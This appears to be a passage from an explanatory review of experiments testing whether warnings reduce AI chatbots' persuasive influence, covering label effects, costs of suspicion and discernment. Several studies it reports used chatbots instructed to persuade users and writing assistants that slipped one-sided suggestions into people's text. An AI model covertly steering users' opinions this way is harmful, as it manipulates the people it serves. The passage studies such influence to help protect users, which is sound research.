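| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | You are talking to an AI | Conversation | Argued for a policy | Practically none |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | This AI has instructions to persuade you | Conversation | Argued for a policy | Cut by about half |
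| Orchinik and Rand | AI can be prompted to persuade | Conversation | Usually argued against the user's view | Cut by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | No AI is perfectly neutral | Conversation | Corrected an economic belief | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | This AI is biased against your party | Conversation | Corrected an economic belief | Cut by 23% to 28% |
| Dolan | This assistant is biased | Essay writing | Suggested one-sided text | No reduction |

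Studies have directly tested only the effect of the message. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept the chatbot and the task the same, and found that disclosing the instructions worked but the AI label did not. DiGiuseppe and Robison did the same with the accusation of partisan bias and the general note. Neither result explains why the warning failed in the writing experiment, because those participants learned that the assistant was biased.

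The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differ. In a conversation, the chatbot makes the arguments, and a person who has read a warning can answer them. A writing assistant offers to finish the writer's own sentence, so the writer has nobody to argue with. The researchers raised the possibility, among others, that people form their opinions partly from what they find themselves writing. If so, knowing where the words came from may not help much. This is still a guess, which researchers could test by giving the same warning to people who discuss an issue with a slanted chatbot and to people who write about that issue with a slanted assistant.

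The co-writing team also wonders whether warnings need to appear next to the biased suggestions. In the British experiment, a banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation. But Orchinik and Rand showed their warnings only beforehand, as did DiGiuseppe and Robison, and those warnings worked. A constant reminder is therefore unnecessary in a conversation, though it might still help during a writing task, when people are busy with something else.

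The warning's effect may also depend on what writers thought they should look for. Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. A writer watching for false statements would find little wrong with individually reasonable suggestions that are slanted only as a set.

Finally, the warning may have had a small effect that the experiment missed. If it had worked as well as the stronger warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, it would have reduced the shift of almost half a point by only about an eighth of a point. With 1,097 people divided among several groups, the experiment could easily have missed a difference that small, though a reduction by half would have been harder to miss.

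In every case where a warning worked, the chatbot had instructions to persuade. It would be premature to assume that a warning that works in a debate also protects people from a mild slant in an ordinary answer.

### What suspicion costs

A warning that makes a chatbot less persuasive isn't necessarily good for the user. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their chatbot to be truthful and not to make up evidence. Among people who strongly held one of the mistaken beliefs, about 12 fewer in every 100 abandoned it completely after the stronger warning. Some of the six topics are debatable, since whether a government in financial difficulty should cut spending depends partly on values. But on a question such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves, the warning mostly kept people from correcting a mistake.

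The warnings also reduced persuasion whether or not they were accurate. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left, but everyone talked to the same model, which defended the economists' consensus to both groups. Most tests have found that ChatGPT leans left, yet the warnings reduced persuasion, if anything, more among Democrats, though the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). Politicians who want supporters to ignore a chatbot's unwelcome facts can therefore expect some success if they call it biased, whichever way it leans. The researchers told participants afterwards that the evidence on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive.

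Distrust can also spread beyond the conversation. DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning reduced general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and made people less willing to use ChatGPT to challenge their opinions again. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust, and take this as a sign that their warning was at least partly targeted. But they estimated a fall of 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval extending to 2.4. If trust scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a fall of 2.4 would be about 0.10 standard deviations. The two results are therefore compatible, and Orchinik and Rand's warning may also have slightly reduced trust.

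### Discernment

What users need is discernment, which means resisting misleading influence while still accepting sound information. Suppose one chatbot claims, misleadingly, that studies prove that executions deter murder. Another accurately reports that researchers have not shown this. The table gives invented numbers of people, out of 100 in each group, who accept what they read:

| Chatbot's statement | Without a warning | With a warning |
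|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 40 | 20 |
| Accurate | 60 | 30 |

The warning halves the influence of both chatbots, from 40 people to 20 for the misleading one and from 60 to 30 for the accurate one. The gap between them, a simple measure of discernment, shrinks from 20 people to 10. In an experiment that included only the misleading chatbot, the warning would look like a success. A better warning would halve the misleading chatbot's influence and leave the accurate one's almost unchanged.

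Whether the warning in the table does more good than harm depends on how often chatbots mislead people. If 90 of every 100 statements are accurate, people without a warning will reject 36 accurate statements and accept 4 misleading ones, for a total of 40 mistakes. With a warning, they will make 65 mistakes, nearly all of them rejections of accurate statements. If 90 of every 100 statements are misleading, the warning reduces mistakes from 40 to 25. Being suspicious of every statement therefore suits someone facing a propaganda campaign better than someone using a mostly reliable chatbot.

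No experiment on warnings covered both rows of this table. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot defended an expert consensus. Orchinik and Rand chose issues with reasonable arguments on both sides. They call for research on how to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical in general.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, came closer to protecting users with a longer intervention. They had 274 Americans either watch a video about the history of AI or complete a tutorial in which they played a language model in training. Participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no stated cause, or recommended a hotel. The tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% (confidence interval 4% to 65%). The chatbot succeeded less often with the tutorial group in all three situations, including the charity appeal.

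The amounts people paid hinted at discernment. Among those who gave anything, people who had completed the tutorial gave more to the charity than those who had watched the video ($72 on average, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43, compared with $61). But these averages leave out everyone who refused, and since the tutorial affected who refused, the remaining givers in the two groups may have been different kinds of people. With fewer than 50 participants per group on average, the experiment was also too small to establish whether the tutorial made people more discerning.

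Labels can also reduce belief in accurate information. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, readers doubt headlines with this label even when they are true or written by a human, because readers assume that AI did all the work.

Discernment is harder to define on questions of value, because there is no accurate verdict for the user to accept. A discerning reader of the It-depends answer would take the evidence about wrongful convictions seriously and still ask how supporters of the death penalty would reply. A reader who was only suspicious might reject the evidence and never learn about the missing argument. Supplying that argument might work better than warning people about bias, but none of these experiments compared the two.
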